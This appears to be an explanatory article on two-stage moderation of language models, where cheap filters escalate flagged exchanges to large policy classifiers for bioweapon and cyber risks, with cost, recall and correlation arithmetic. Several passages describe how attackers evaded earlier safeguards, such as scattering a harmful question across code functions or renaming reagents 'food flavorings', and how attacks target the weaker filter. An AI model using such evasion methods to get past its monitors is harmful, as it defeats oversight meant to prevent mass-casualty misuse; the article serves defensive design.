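# Large policy classifiers behind cheap filters: tiered moderation of language models in high-sensitivity contexts

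## What a policy classifier does and how it differs from a cheap filter

Companies train their public language models to refuse dangerous requests. For a few subjects, chiefly biological weapons and cyber attacks, they do not rely on that training alone and use a second model to check the first model's conversations. This second model, called a *large classifier*, is dedicated to judging content against a written policy. It is usually a language model that engineers have fine-tuned or prompted for the job. The *policy* states what the deployed model may and may not help with. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its policy a constitution. One of its examples is that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

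Running such a model on every conversation is expensive, and most conversations have nothing to do with weapons. So companies first run a *cheap filter* over all traffic. This can be a set of rules, a small text classifier, a topic classifier or an *activation probe*, which is a very small classifier that runs on the internal states the deployed model has already computed. The filter passes only the conversations it flags to the large classifier. Engineers call a series of classifiers like this, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, a *cascade*.

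### One question on its way through

Suppose a user writes that a respiratory virus is growing poorly in their cell culture and asks what to change. A vaccine researcher might well ask this, but so might someone who intends harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment among the kinds of help that OpenAI restricts for ordinary users, so the question is close to the boundary between allowed and restricted help.

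The system card for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, a 2025 product that browses and acts on a user's behalf, describes the next steps in some detail. The deployed model drafts a reply. OpenAI has trained it to refuse all help with weapons and to keep to generalities on *dual-use* topics, those with both peaceful and harmful applications. With this training but no classifier, the model responded safely 87.9% of the time to hard prompts from red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) with doctorates relevant to biosafety.

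The cheap filter runs on the user's message, on calls to external tools and on the final output. It is a topical classifier that detects only whether the content concerns biology. Like most classifiers, it produces a *score*, a number for how strongly the content resembles what the engineers are looking for. The engineers choose a *threshold*, the score above which the filter flags the content. OpenAI set the threshold so that the filter would catch at least 95% of biology-related content. The virus question easily scores above the threshold, and a question about sourdough presumably does too.

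The flagged content then goes to the large classifier, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out intermediate steps before it reaches a verdict. It sorts the reply into a taxonomy of biological threats:

- *Biological weaponization* is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders.
- *High-risk dual use* is any help that gives real uplift in designing, modifying, propagating, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even where the purpose is a vaccine.
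- *Low-risk dual use* is general explanation that would not directly enable anyone to run an experiment.

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presents OpenAI's scheme as red, yellow and green categories. The virus question falls in the yellow category.

The outcome now depends more on the reply than on the question. If the deployed model gave only general reasons why viral cultures fail, the user gets the answer. If it proposed specific, workable changes to the procedure, the reply counts as help with propagating a self-replicating agent and the system blocks it. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a block also triggers an automated review, with human reviewers where needed. No person reads the draft while the user waits; human reviewers come in later, mostly to look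 at the account. If an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI may apply stricter blocking, invite its owner to apply for a trusted access programme, or suspend the account. A vetted laboratory in that programme can get the detailed answer that is blocked for the general public.

### How a model yields a score, and the term "policy head"

A language model ordinarily produces text, and a threshold needs a number. *Shieldstral* (2026), a safety classifier with 3 billion parameters, gets one by taking a plain-language question about a safety concern together with the content, and comparing the weight the model gives to "yes" and to "no" as its next word. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) drops the word-producing part of its model and puts a *head* in its place. A head is an output layer that turns a model's internal representation into a decision. In this case it computes

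$$p_t = \operatorname{softmax}(W h_t + b)_{\text{UNSAFE}}$$

where $h_t$ is the list of 1,024 numbers that the model has computed at position $t$ of the reply, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $p_t$ is the resulting probability that the reply is unsafe. Since the model reads from left to right, $h_t$ depends only on the prompt and the reply so far, and a single pass gives a verdict at every position.

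"Policy head" would be a natural name for a head that applies a content policy, but the term has no settled use in moderation. It can refer to a head on a separate model, such as HaloGuard's, which has to process the whole exchange itself. It can also refer to a head on the chat model. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) adds a classification head to the chat model's last layer, next to the head that predicts the next word. Because the chat model has already processed the exchange, the classification takes less than a millisecond. An activation probe is also a head on the chat model, so "policy head" may mean the cheap filter rather than the large classifier.

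Some designs give each policy its own head. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) reports that, for images, training one classifier per policy and pooling the results did significantly worse than using a single head for all policies.

In reinforcement learning, the phrase does have a fixed but unrelated meaning, because a policy there is a rule for choosing actions. The policy head of the game-playing program in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) outputs a probability for each possible next move, while its value head predicts who will win. *Chessformer* (2026) uses both terms in the same way.

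### Counting the mistakes

A classifier can miss harmful exchanges or flag harmless ones. *Recall* is the share of harmful exchanges that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags.

For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI reported a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 for the topical filter, scored on detecting biology-related rather than harmful content. On a separate test, the reasoning monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647, so it missed about one in six dangerous replies, and about a third of its flags were wrong. OpenAI built that test from jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version and from borderline dual-use cases, so results on ordinary traffic should be better. The company says it chose high recall knowing that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

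Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all traffic that is truly harmful. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million exchanges, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Refusing every flagged exchange would deny about 10,000 people a legitimate answer in order to stop 95 harmful exchanges.

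### The two stages compared

| | Cheap filter | Large classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Often a fragment, such as the prompt alone | At best the whole exchange |
| Question | Is this about biology? Does it look like an attack? | Does this reply break a given clause of the policy? |
| Context and intent | Little capacity | Much more, within one conversation |
| Cost and delay | Low enough to run on everything | High enough to ration |
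| Result of a flag | Escalation | Refusal, sometimes a review of the account |

Real systems depart from these tendencies, most clearly in the input they use. A large classifier may still read only half of an exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how attackers got past an earlier Anthropic system that judged prompts and replies separately. Some scattered a harmful question across a codebase as functions that each returned a few words, and told the model to put the pieces together. Others had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that the reply read like a recipe. Anthropic then built an *exchange classifier*, which judges the reply together with the prompt that produced it. Red-teamers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the old system, and they found 2 in about 226,000 on the new one. The rate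 fell by more than half, though the counts are small, and the safeguards needed about 50% more compute. A cheap filter can also use more than a fragment of the exchange. For example, a probe on the deployed model can draw on the prompt as well as the reply, because the model's internal states already reflect the prompt.

The companies' first-stage filters also look for different things. OpenAI's looks for a topic, while Anthropic's, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, targets jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. A topical filter sends many harmless requests, such as homework questions, to the next stage, but topics are easy to detect, and an attacker has to disguise the whole subject to get past it. A filter for attacks can pass on fewer requests, but attacks are harder to identify.

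The second-stage classifier applies the policy, but it need not take the policy text as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which presents two openly available reasoning classifiers, notes that a traditional classifier never receives the text. It infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples and has to be retrained when the policy changes. The reasoning classifiers do take the policy as input, so a developer can rewrite a clause and apply it at once. Anthropic instead trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from the constitution.

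A classifier needs little context to tell that a text is about viruses, but much more to tell whether it would help somebody grow one. OpenAI recommends reasoning classifiers for domains too nuanced for small ones, though it notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform one that reasons directly from the policy. Intent is even harder to judge, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can type the same sentence. Trusted access programmes exist partly because the text alone can't distinguish the two. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time also can't detect a user who combines individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts into a harmful whole, a risk OpenAI warns about.

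OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. To avoid making users wait, it sometimes runs the reasoning model alongside the conversation and steps in afterwards. In higher-risk uses of Astra, a warning from the first stage pauses the reply on the user's screen while a separate check runs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that a cascade missed fewer violations than the language model alone, while using that model less than 10% of the time. The paper's findings informed the company's defences against cyber misuse.

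A filter can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, because a false alarm only uses some computing and perhaps causes a short delay (last row of the table). The user need never know about it. Anthropic compares escalation to passing a customer on to a manager. Cunningham and colleagues measured how often this happens in a *shadow deployment*, a trial on real traffic in which the classifiers' decisions have no effect. The *escalation rate* (the share of traffic that the filter sends on) was about 5.5%, and the *refusal rate* (the share that the whole system would have blocked) was 0.05%. Only about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have been refused, so blocking everything the filter flagged would have produced about 110 times as many refusals.

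The large classifier can clear harmless exchanges that the filter flags by mistake, but it never receives the harmful ones that the filter misses. Engineers therefore tune the filter for high recall and leave precision to the large classifier.

### High-sensitivity contexts

A *high-sensitivity context* is a use or domain in which a missed violation could cause severe or irreversible harm. Biological and chemical weapons are the standard examples. Anthropic's policy also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, and OpenAI now applies the same two-stage design to cyber attacks. In its planning for Astra, OpenAI considers a self-spreading exploit against widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system that causes losses in the billions.

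Severity is the defining mark, but these domains have other things in common. Violations are rare. The 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's system would have refused includes its false alarms, so the harmful exchanges it caught came to at most one in 2,000. (How many it missed, a refusal rate cannot show.)

Violators are also motivated, and they come back. OpenAI expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would have to probe the model for weeks or months, because one answer would not be enough. Such repeated probing gives the company many chances to notice the account. Needing many answers also makes an attacker especially value a *universal jailbreak*, a single prompting strategy that defeats the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain.

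Engineers call harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones *hard negatives*. For example, security researchers write working exploits to prove that a flaw is real, but criminals write exploits too. In tests by OpenAI, Astra completed 2.4% of exploit-writing tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for approved defenders. OpenAI deliberately made the standard safeguards this strict, although they block a great deal of legitimate work.

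Some sensitive domains fit only part of this description. OpenAI uses the same pairing of a fast filter and a reasoning model for conversations about self-harm. The harm can be just as irreversible, and many innocent conversations resemble concerning ones, but a person in distress is not usually trying to defeat a classifier, so missed cases are more likely to come from ambiguous language than from deliberate disguise.

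## When a second, expensive stage is worth its cost

A cascade saves money when the cheap filter keeps enough traffic away from the large classifier. Let $c_1$ be the cost of running the filter on one exchange, $c_2$ the cost of running the large classifier on one exchange, and $e$ the escalation rate. Every exchange incurs the first cost, and a share $e$ incurs the second as well, so the average cost per exchange is

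$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

The large classifier alone would cost $c_2$ per exchange. The cascade is therefore cheaper when

$$e < 1 - \frac{c_1}{c_2}$$

If the filter costs a thousandth as much as the large classifier, the cascade is cheaper at any escalation rate below 99.9%, so even a filter that escalates most traffic saves money. The break-even rate matters more when the filter is itself a language model. Cunningham and colleagues built an intermediate system whose first stage cost about a third as much as the second, so its break-even escalation rate was about 67%. Roughly 10% of traffic reached the second stage, so the whole cascade cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33/0.43, or 77%, of that total, which matches the share they report. Escalating less would have saved them little, because most of the cost came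 from the filter itself. They needed a cheaper filter, and their next system used an activation probe.

The formula treats $c_2$ as a single number, but long conversations cost more to classify than short ones. For this reason, *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a method for searching document collections with language models, adds up the later costs record by record. If suspicious exchanges tend to be long, an estimate of $c_2$ based on ordinary traffic will be too low, so $c_2$ has to be the average over escalated exchanges.

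*The Alignment Tax* (2026), which arranges several detectors of unreliable answers in a cascade, shows that a cascade never costs more than running all of its detectors on every input. This guarantee is fairly weak, because a cascade can still cost more than running its last stage alone if the escalation rate is above the break-even point.

### The recall ceiling

The best-known early cascade is the 38-stage face detector that Viola and Jones described in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001). Almost none of the patches in a photograph contain a face, so they designed the detector to discard most patches with very little computing. The first stage checks only two simple features, such as whether the eye region is darker than the cheeks, and takes about 60 processor instructions. They lowered its threshold until it detected every face in a validation set,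 at which point it also let through 40% of the patches without one. On a difficult test set, the complete detector computed an average of 10 features per patch, out of more than 6,000. Viola and Jones credit an earlier detector by Rowley and colleagues with a similar idea, in which a fast network picked out regions for a slower one.

They set the threshold so low because no later stage can recover a face that the first stage has discarded. The same holds for moderation. If the system blocks an exchange only when both stages flag it, total recall is

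$$R = R_1 \times R_{2|1} \le R_1$$

where $R_1$ is the filter's recall and $R_{2|1}$ is the share of the harmful exchanges it passes on that the large classifier then flags. A filter with 95% recall limits the whole system to 95%, however good the large classifier is. Losses also add up over many stages: ten stages that each keep 99% of the harmful exchanges reaching them keep about 90% between them.

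Medical testing follows the same logic. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on diagnosing neglected tropical diseases, cites HIV programmes, which use a highly sensitive test first and then confirm the positives with a highly specific one. The second test can be expensive because few people need it.

Viola and Jones observed that the examples surviving the first stage of a cascade are harder than typical ones, so later stages have more false positives at any given detection rate. In moderation, the filter removes requests for recipes and holiday plans and leaves questions about virology, so a false positive rate measured on all traffic will understate the large classifier's rate on what remains.

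### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its large classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, and costs \$0.001 a call. Its filter costs a thousandth as much per call, has a recall of 95%, and flags 5% of harmless traffic. The two stages err independently.

The price per call is realistic for a small language model. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of cascades for security logs, reports about \$0.0008 per call for a small model and \$0.009 for a larger one.

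| Arrangement | Harmful caught (of 100) | Harmless refused | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large classifier on everything | 90 | 5,000 | \$10,000 |
| Cascade, strict filter (95% recall, 5% escalated) | 85.5 | 250 | \$510 |
| Cascade, loose filter (99% recall, 15% escalated) | 89.1 | 750 | \$1,510 |
| Both on everything, block if either flags (strict filter) | 99.5 | 505,000 | \$10,010 |

With the strict filter, the large classifier receives 95 harmful exchanges and about 500,000 harmless ones. It flags 90% of the harmful ones, or 85.5. The classifier calls cost about \$500, and the filter adds \$10.

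Compared with running the large classifier on everything, this cascade misses 4.5 more cases and saves \$9,490, or about \$2,100 per additional missed case. If those were the only two options, the cascade would be the better choice only if a missed case cost less than about \$2,100.

But the company can also loosen the filter. At 99% recall and 15% escalation, the cascade makes 3.6 more catches for another \$1,000, or about \$280 each. Going from there to the large classifier on everything adds only 0.9 catches for a further \$8,490, or about \$9,400 each. So a company that puts the cost of a missed case at \$5,000 should loosen its filter and stop there. (Engineers find the cost-minimising threshold by making this kind of comparison over the whole range of settings.)

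These costs depend heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, catching each additional one would cost ten times as much, about \$2,800 by loosening the filter or \$94,000 by dropping it. Companies can't know their base rate exactly because they have to guess how many violations they miss.

### Blocking if either stage flags

The last row of the table shows a *parallel* arrangement, in which both stages judge every exchange and either can block it. In the terminology of *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, this arrangement combines results by the OR rule, while a cascade that needs both flags uses the AND rule. Under the OR rule, a harmful exchange gets through only if both stages miss it, which happens 5% × 10% = 0.5% of the time. But every false alarm from the filter becomes a refusal, and the company turns away about half a million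 harmless requests a day.

No company could run a public product that way. The OR rule is tolerable only if the filter's threshold is high enough that it rarely flags harmless exchanges, but then it also catches far fewer harmful ones. Suppose it catches 40% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. The parallel arrangement then catches 94 of the 100 harmful exchanges and refuses about 10,000 harmless requests, twice as many as the large classifier alone.

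Under the AND rule, putting a filter in front of a large classifier can only lower recall, so the common description of a cascade as *defence in depth* can mislead. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the term to mean having several protections, so that safety survives if some of them fail. If two protections each fail 10% of the time, and fail independently, both fail only 1% of the time. That arithmetic applies when any one protection can stop the harm, as under the OR rule. Under the AND rule, both stages must flag the harm, so their recalls multiply instead. The cascade as a whole still adds depth, because it works alongside the deployed model's own training to refuse.

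Google DeepMind's design, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, combines the two rules by giving the probe a lower and an upper threshold. The probe passes exchanges below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and the language model decides the rest. If the company in the invented example used the loose filter's setting as the lower threshold and the 40% setting as the upper one, it would catch about 93 harmful exchanges for about \$1,500 a day and refuse about 5,750 harmless ones. That is higher recall than the large classifier achieves alone, at 15% of the price but with 15% more false refusals. This helps explain how Google's cascade could miss fewer violations than its language model did alone. Recall is still capped, now by the lower threshold. Anthropic's final system gets a related benefit by averaging the probe's score with the large classifier's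 score on escalated exchanges.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

Independence is a convenient assumption, and it is often false. An exchange that is hard for one classifier tends to be hard for another. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two stages' flags on harmful exchanges, where 0 means no association. The share that both stages flag is

$$R = R_1 R_2 + \rho\sqrt{R_1(1-R_1)\,R_2(1-R_2)}$$

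*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses the same identity for the share of attacks that get past two safeguards.

A positive correlation between the two stages' misses *raises* a cascade's recall, because nothing is lost when the filter drops an exchange that the large classifier would have missed anyway. In the worked example, the number of exchanges caught by the strict cascade rises from 85.5 to at most 90. If the two stages never miss the same exchange, the number falls to 85. The cascade therefore catches between 85 and 90 whatever the correlation, provided that each stage's own recall stays the same.

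The estimate for harmless traffic is much more sensitive to the independence assumption. The same formula applies, with false positive rates in place of recalls, and a correlation of only 0.05 raises the number of harmless refusals from 250 to about 2,700. At the highest correlation possible with these rates, about 0.1, the filter escalates every exchange that the large classifier wrongly flags, so it prevents none of the 5,000 harmless refusals.

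Anthropic's results hint that the second case is closer to reality. Cunningham and colleagues report that their exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic and the later cascade, which escalated about 10% of traffic, refused 0.036%. If the two stages had raised false alarms independently, the filter should have removed about nine in ten of the large classifier's. The comparison is rough, because the two systems used different large classifiers and some of the refusals were presumably correct. Still, a company should expect its cascade to refuse nearly as many harmless users as the large classifier would alone, and treat the 250 and 750 in the table as best cases.

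*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, notes that a second judge adds nothing if it always repeats the first one's mistakes. It warns that two judges from the same model family tend towards this even with different prompts. It recommends making the second stage meaningfully different, for example by using a model from another provider or a different kind of evidence.

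Under the OR rule, correlation reduces recall instead. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) described both effects in veterinary testing. In *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, they showed that positive dependence lowers the sensitivity of parallel testing and the specificity of serial testing.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on AI agents miss actions that should be blocked, such as deleting a production database. The test set had 560 such actions, and an action went ahead only if every check let it through. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% of these actions missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of pattern-matching rules that missed 13.4%, paired with one such judge, missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under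 independence. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own misses by 20% but stopped none of the actions that three judges together had let through. A stage's performance on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it improves the combined system.

Some of this overlap comes from the difficulty of the cases, so using a different mechanism would not remove it. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' overlap to difficulty, depending on the measure. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023 and could not show that any pair failed together more often than two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model did. They also calculated a combined false refusal rate of 60% from tests of the individual safeguards, but the assembled stack's measured rate was 83%.

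Probes look fairly promising because they may make different mistakes from separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all were trained on similar data.

### An attacker who aims at the filter

An attacker can change both the set of harmful exchanges and each stage's recall, which have been treated as fixed so far. If an exchange is caught only when both stages flag it, the attacker has to evade only one of them, and the filter is usually easier to evade. Suppose someone finds a phrasing that cuts the filter's recall to 20% and leaves the large classifier's at 90%. The cascade then catches about 18 of 100 such exchanges, while the large classifier alone would catch 90.

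A filter that does well on ordinary tests can still fail. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the prompts their attack produced, because the attack searched for wordings that moved the probe's score into the harmless range. Their attacker knew exactly how the probe worked, unlike an ordinary user of a commercial model. But a filter can also fail without an attacker. The rule set in Yang's study missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection it was not designed for.

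A parallel arrangement is harder to beat in this way because one prompt has to get past both stages, but Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work in which attackers defeated a pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence.

The worked example therefore understates the large classifier's value on unescalated traffic. On an ordinary day, running it on all traffic adds 0.9 catches over the loose cascade. Once an attacker finds a way around the filter, it could add dozens. A company can get part of that protection by loosening the filter, because the attacker then has to push the score lower to avoid escalation.

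### What a missed case costs

The price of a catch, whether \$280 or \$9,400, should be compared with the expected cost of a miss. Most missed exchanges lead to nothing, so that cost is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. If one missed exchange in a million contributed to a loss of \$10 billion, each miss would cost \$10,000 on average, and running the large classifier on everything would just about pay for itself.

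Nobody knows the probability. If it were one in a billion, each miss would cost \$10, and even loosening the filter at \$280 a catch would waste money. Disagreements about whether to pay for the large classifier are often disagreements about this probability, and classifier tests can't settle them.

Reusable jailbreaks are a reason to raise the estimated harm of a miss. Suppose an attacker needs eight answers, and each attempt has an independent 14.5% chance of getting past the strict cascade. The attacker would need about 55 attempts on average, including 47 blocked ones that could expose the account. An attacker with a universal jailbreak might need only eight attempts, trigger no blocks, and be able to share the method with others. One miss that reveals a reusable method may therefore do more damage than many isolated misses, but average recall does not distinguish between them. This is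 why Cunningham and colleagues judge their systems largely by how hard it is for red-teamers to find such a method.

### The case against spending more

In the worked example, the large classifier alone refuses about 55 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches. Many of those harmless requests will come from virologists and security researchers. If each wrongful refusal costs its user \$50 in lost time (another invented figure), 5,000 a day cost \$250,000, which is 25 times the computing bill. On that assumption, the company should worry much more about the large classifier's false positive rate than about its price.

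Cunningham and colleagues write that an earlier set of Anthropic classifiers was less practical to deploy because it refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs. At 10 million exchanges a day, that refusal rate would be 38,000 refusals a day.

When Google DeepMind's researchers chose their probe's threshold, they weighted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks and 25 times as heavily as the false positive rate on hard negatives. At the example's base rate, attacks are so rare that one missed attack would still count as much as about 10,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic. The weights protect the general public well but give little protection to security researchers, the people most likely to be refused.

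Choosing the loose cascade over running the large classifier on everything frees \$8,490 a day, or about \$3.1 million a year, which could be spent on making the deployed model itself safer. According to the Google paper, current methods of training models to refuse are not robust enough to rely on. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead removes dangerous material from the data that a model first learns from. The developer pays for this once rather than on every exchange. Filtering the data also combines well with other defences. For example, adding circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers, made the filtered models more resistant to prompts containing worked examples. However, a model without the dangerous knowledge can't help a vetted laboratory either, so this approach fits poorly with trusted access programmes.

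The other option is to spend the \$8,490 on account checks, where reviewers could notice a pattern such as the 47 blocked attempts above. The loose cascade blocks about 840 exchanges a day in the example, so the money would pay for about \$10 of human review on each. If correlated errors push blocks towards 5,000 a day, that falls to under \$2, enough only for a glance. The Google paper gives this option some support. It reports that its own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt, and it presents user-level strategies as a complement.

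Account checks depend on the classifiers, though, because reviewers need flags to decide which accounts to open, and a user with a good universal jailbreak produces few flags. With a filter this cheap, it is easy to justify adding some second stage and loosening the filter to send it more traffic. The last \$8,490 a day is harder to justify and would probably do more good in account review, unless the company has reason to think that attackers already know how to get past the filter.

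## How the large classifier is built and trained

The worked example assumed a large classifier with 90% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate. Whether a company gets one that good depends mostly on the training examples and on whether the classifier learns the policy in training or receives it as text.

### Turning a written policy into examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's method. They began with two lists, one of forbidden content and one of permitted content. For their chemical-weapons classifier, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around the controls on them. The permitted list includes ordinary chemistry, such as how batteries work, and subjects with no chemistry in them, such as gardening. It also includes requests that are harmful but have nothing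 to do with chemistry, such as counterfeiting money. The classifier should let those through, because its only job is chemical weapons. (The deployed model's own training still applies to them.)

The lists then become training data in five steps:

1. A *helpful-only* model, which Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to refuse, writes prompts for the categories on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to each prompt.
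3. Another language model removes any refusals that slipped in, since a refusal with the label "harmful" would teach the classifier the wrong thing.
4. An *augmentation* step multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions and adding known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination.
5. The engineers add a large pool of harmless prompts and replies. Contractors supplied this pool, so no customer conversations went into it.

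An invented policy for a newspaper's chatbot shows what the examples look like:

> The assistant must not give away the answer to any clue in the current prize crossword. It may discuss past puzzles and explain how types of clue work.

| Kind of example | Exchange | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (breaks the clause) | A reader quotes a clue from this week's prize puzzle, and the reply is "teapot" | 1 |
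| Hard negative | A reader quotes a clue from last month's puzzle, and the reply is "teapot" | 0 |
| Ordinary harmless | A reader asks how to repot a fern, and the reply explains it | 0 |

The ordinary example teaches the classifier to ignore most traffic, but it doesn't show where the clause stops applying. A classifier trained only on the harmful example and the fern example could get both right by flagging every mention of a crossword, and the hard negative prevents this. Augmentation would turn each example into many, such as a French version, a badly spelt one, and one in which the reader claims to edit the puzzle page. Each version keeps the original label, even the last, because the clause makes no exception for editors.

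The clause states what it permits as well as what it forbids. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, recommend this for any policy that a language model has to apply. They advise listing the closest permitted cases within each category, usually before the forbidden ones, since most content will not match the category. Their advice is for models that take the policy as a prompt, but such a list is just as useful for training, because each permitted case describes a type of hard negative to generate.

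Sharma and colleagues tested how much the permitted list matters by training classifiers without the examples generated from it, keeping only the fixed pool of harmless text. Including those examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%, and dropping any one of the list's three groups (harmless chemistry, harmless other subjects, and harmful other subjects) made the classifiers worse. The permitted examples probably help a classifier catch attacks because engineers set its threshold to keep false positives under a limit. A classifier that confuses permitted chemistry with weapons work needs a very high threshold to stay under that limit, so it misses more attacks.

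Training worked best when it started from a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, rather than from a chat model. A chat model has already learned to treat certain content as harmful. If it treats every discussion of explosives as harmful, for example, it has to unlearn this before it can apply a policy that covers only chemical weapons. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of data augmentation generally helped too.

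### Scoring a reply as it appears

This system had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. For the prompt classifier, the engineers wrapped each prompt in a template that described the task and ended with the first words of a verdict, and they fine-tuned the model to finish the verdict correctly.

The reply classifier can't wait for the end of the reply, because users see the text as the model produces it. It therefore has a head that gives a score $s_t$ after each *token* (a word or part of a word). Training minimises

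$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y,\,p_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the reply, $y$ is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if not, and $p_t$ is the predicted probability of harm after $t$ tokens. The binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ equals $-y\log p_t-(1-y)\log(1-p_t)$ and grows quickly when the classifier assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The other term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps the model from losing too much of its existing language ability.

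Each reply has one label, and the classifier trains on that label at every position, even before anything harmful has appeared. If the reply "Happy to help, the answer is teapot" breaks the policy, the target is already 1 at "Happy". The classifier therefore learns to predict whether the reply will break the policy. If half of the training replies that open with "Happy to help" go on to break it, the best score after those words is 0.5, even though they are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues noted this problem and changed the loss to avoid it when they trained their probe.

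In use, the system stops a reply for good the first time its score passes the threshold, so what counts is the highest score so far. Sharma and colleagues found that training on this maximum improved performance. But only the highest-scoring token then contributes to learning, which can make training unstable. They therefore used a blend,

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau$$

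and raised $\omega$ steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

The classifier uses a head because that makes it simpler to score text as it streams, although completing a verdict was more accurate for both prompts and replies. The scores usually come early enough to stop a reply before the user sees harmful text. In a test on about 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, the text that a user would have seen before the cutoff was already harmful in 117 cases, as judged by a language model.

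### Judging the prompt and reply together

Anthropic replaced this pair with the exchange classifier after attackers learned to make the prompt and the reply each look harmless by itself.

More training on the same inputs could not have fully fixed this. In the crossword example, the harmful exchange and the hard negative have the same reply, "teapot". A classifier that receives only the reply must score both the same, so the system has to block both or allow both. Real replies can be just as uninformative. For example, "Yes, use the second option" could be the whole reply to a dangerous question or to a question about paint.

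A prompt classifier can identify which puzzle the reader means, but it runs before the model replies. It therefore can't determine whether the reply will reveal the answer or only explain how this type of clue works, which the policy permits. If it blocks every question about the current puzzle, it will also block permitted explanations.

An exchange classifier sees both the prompt and the response. The one that Cunningham and colleagues built first scores the prompt alone, then scores the exchange after each new batch of tokens from the model. The system stores its computation on the prompt to avoid repeating it for every batch. The exchange classifier needed no new training technique, since their existing prompt classifier, trained on the same kind of synthetic data, worked as an exchange classifier without any changes. The prompt template in the earlier paper helps explain this, because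 it already covers every turn of a dialogue, including the model's.

The extra 50% in compute comes from processing the replies with a larger model instead of the small one used in the old system. Cunningham and colleagues also dropped the reply-only classifier to keep the system simple, although it could run alongside the new classifier.

### Categories instead of a yes or no

The monitor in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) assigns a biology reply to one of the three categories described earlier (weaponization, high-risk dual use and low-risk dual use) or to none of them. To draw up these categories, OpenAI and outside specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology mapped how somebody might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and collected dozens of techniques for the different stages. They then picked out the *critical* steps. A step is critical if failing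 at it would severely delay an attacker or make them give up, if it recurs across very different attackers, and if AI help would be central to it.

Separate categories, unlike a single "harmful" label, let a company treat users differently without building another classifier. For example, OpenAI's trusted access programme allows detailed dual-use answers but still blocks weaponization.

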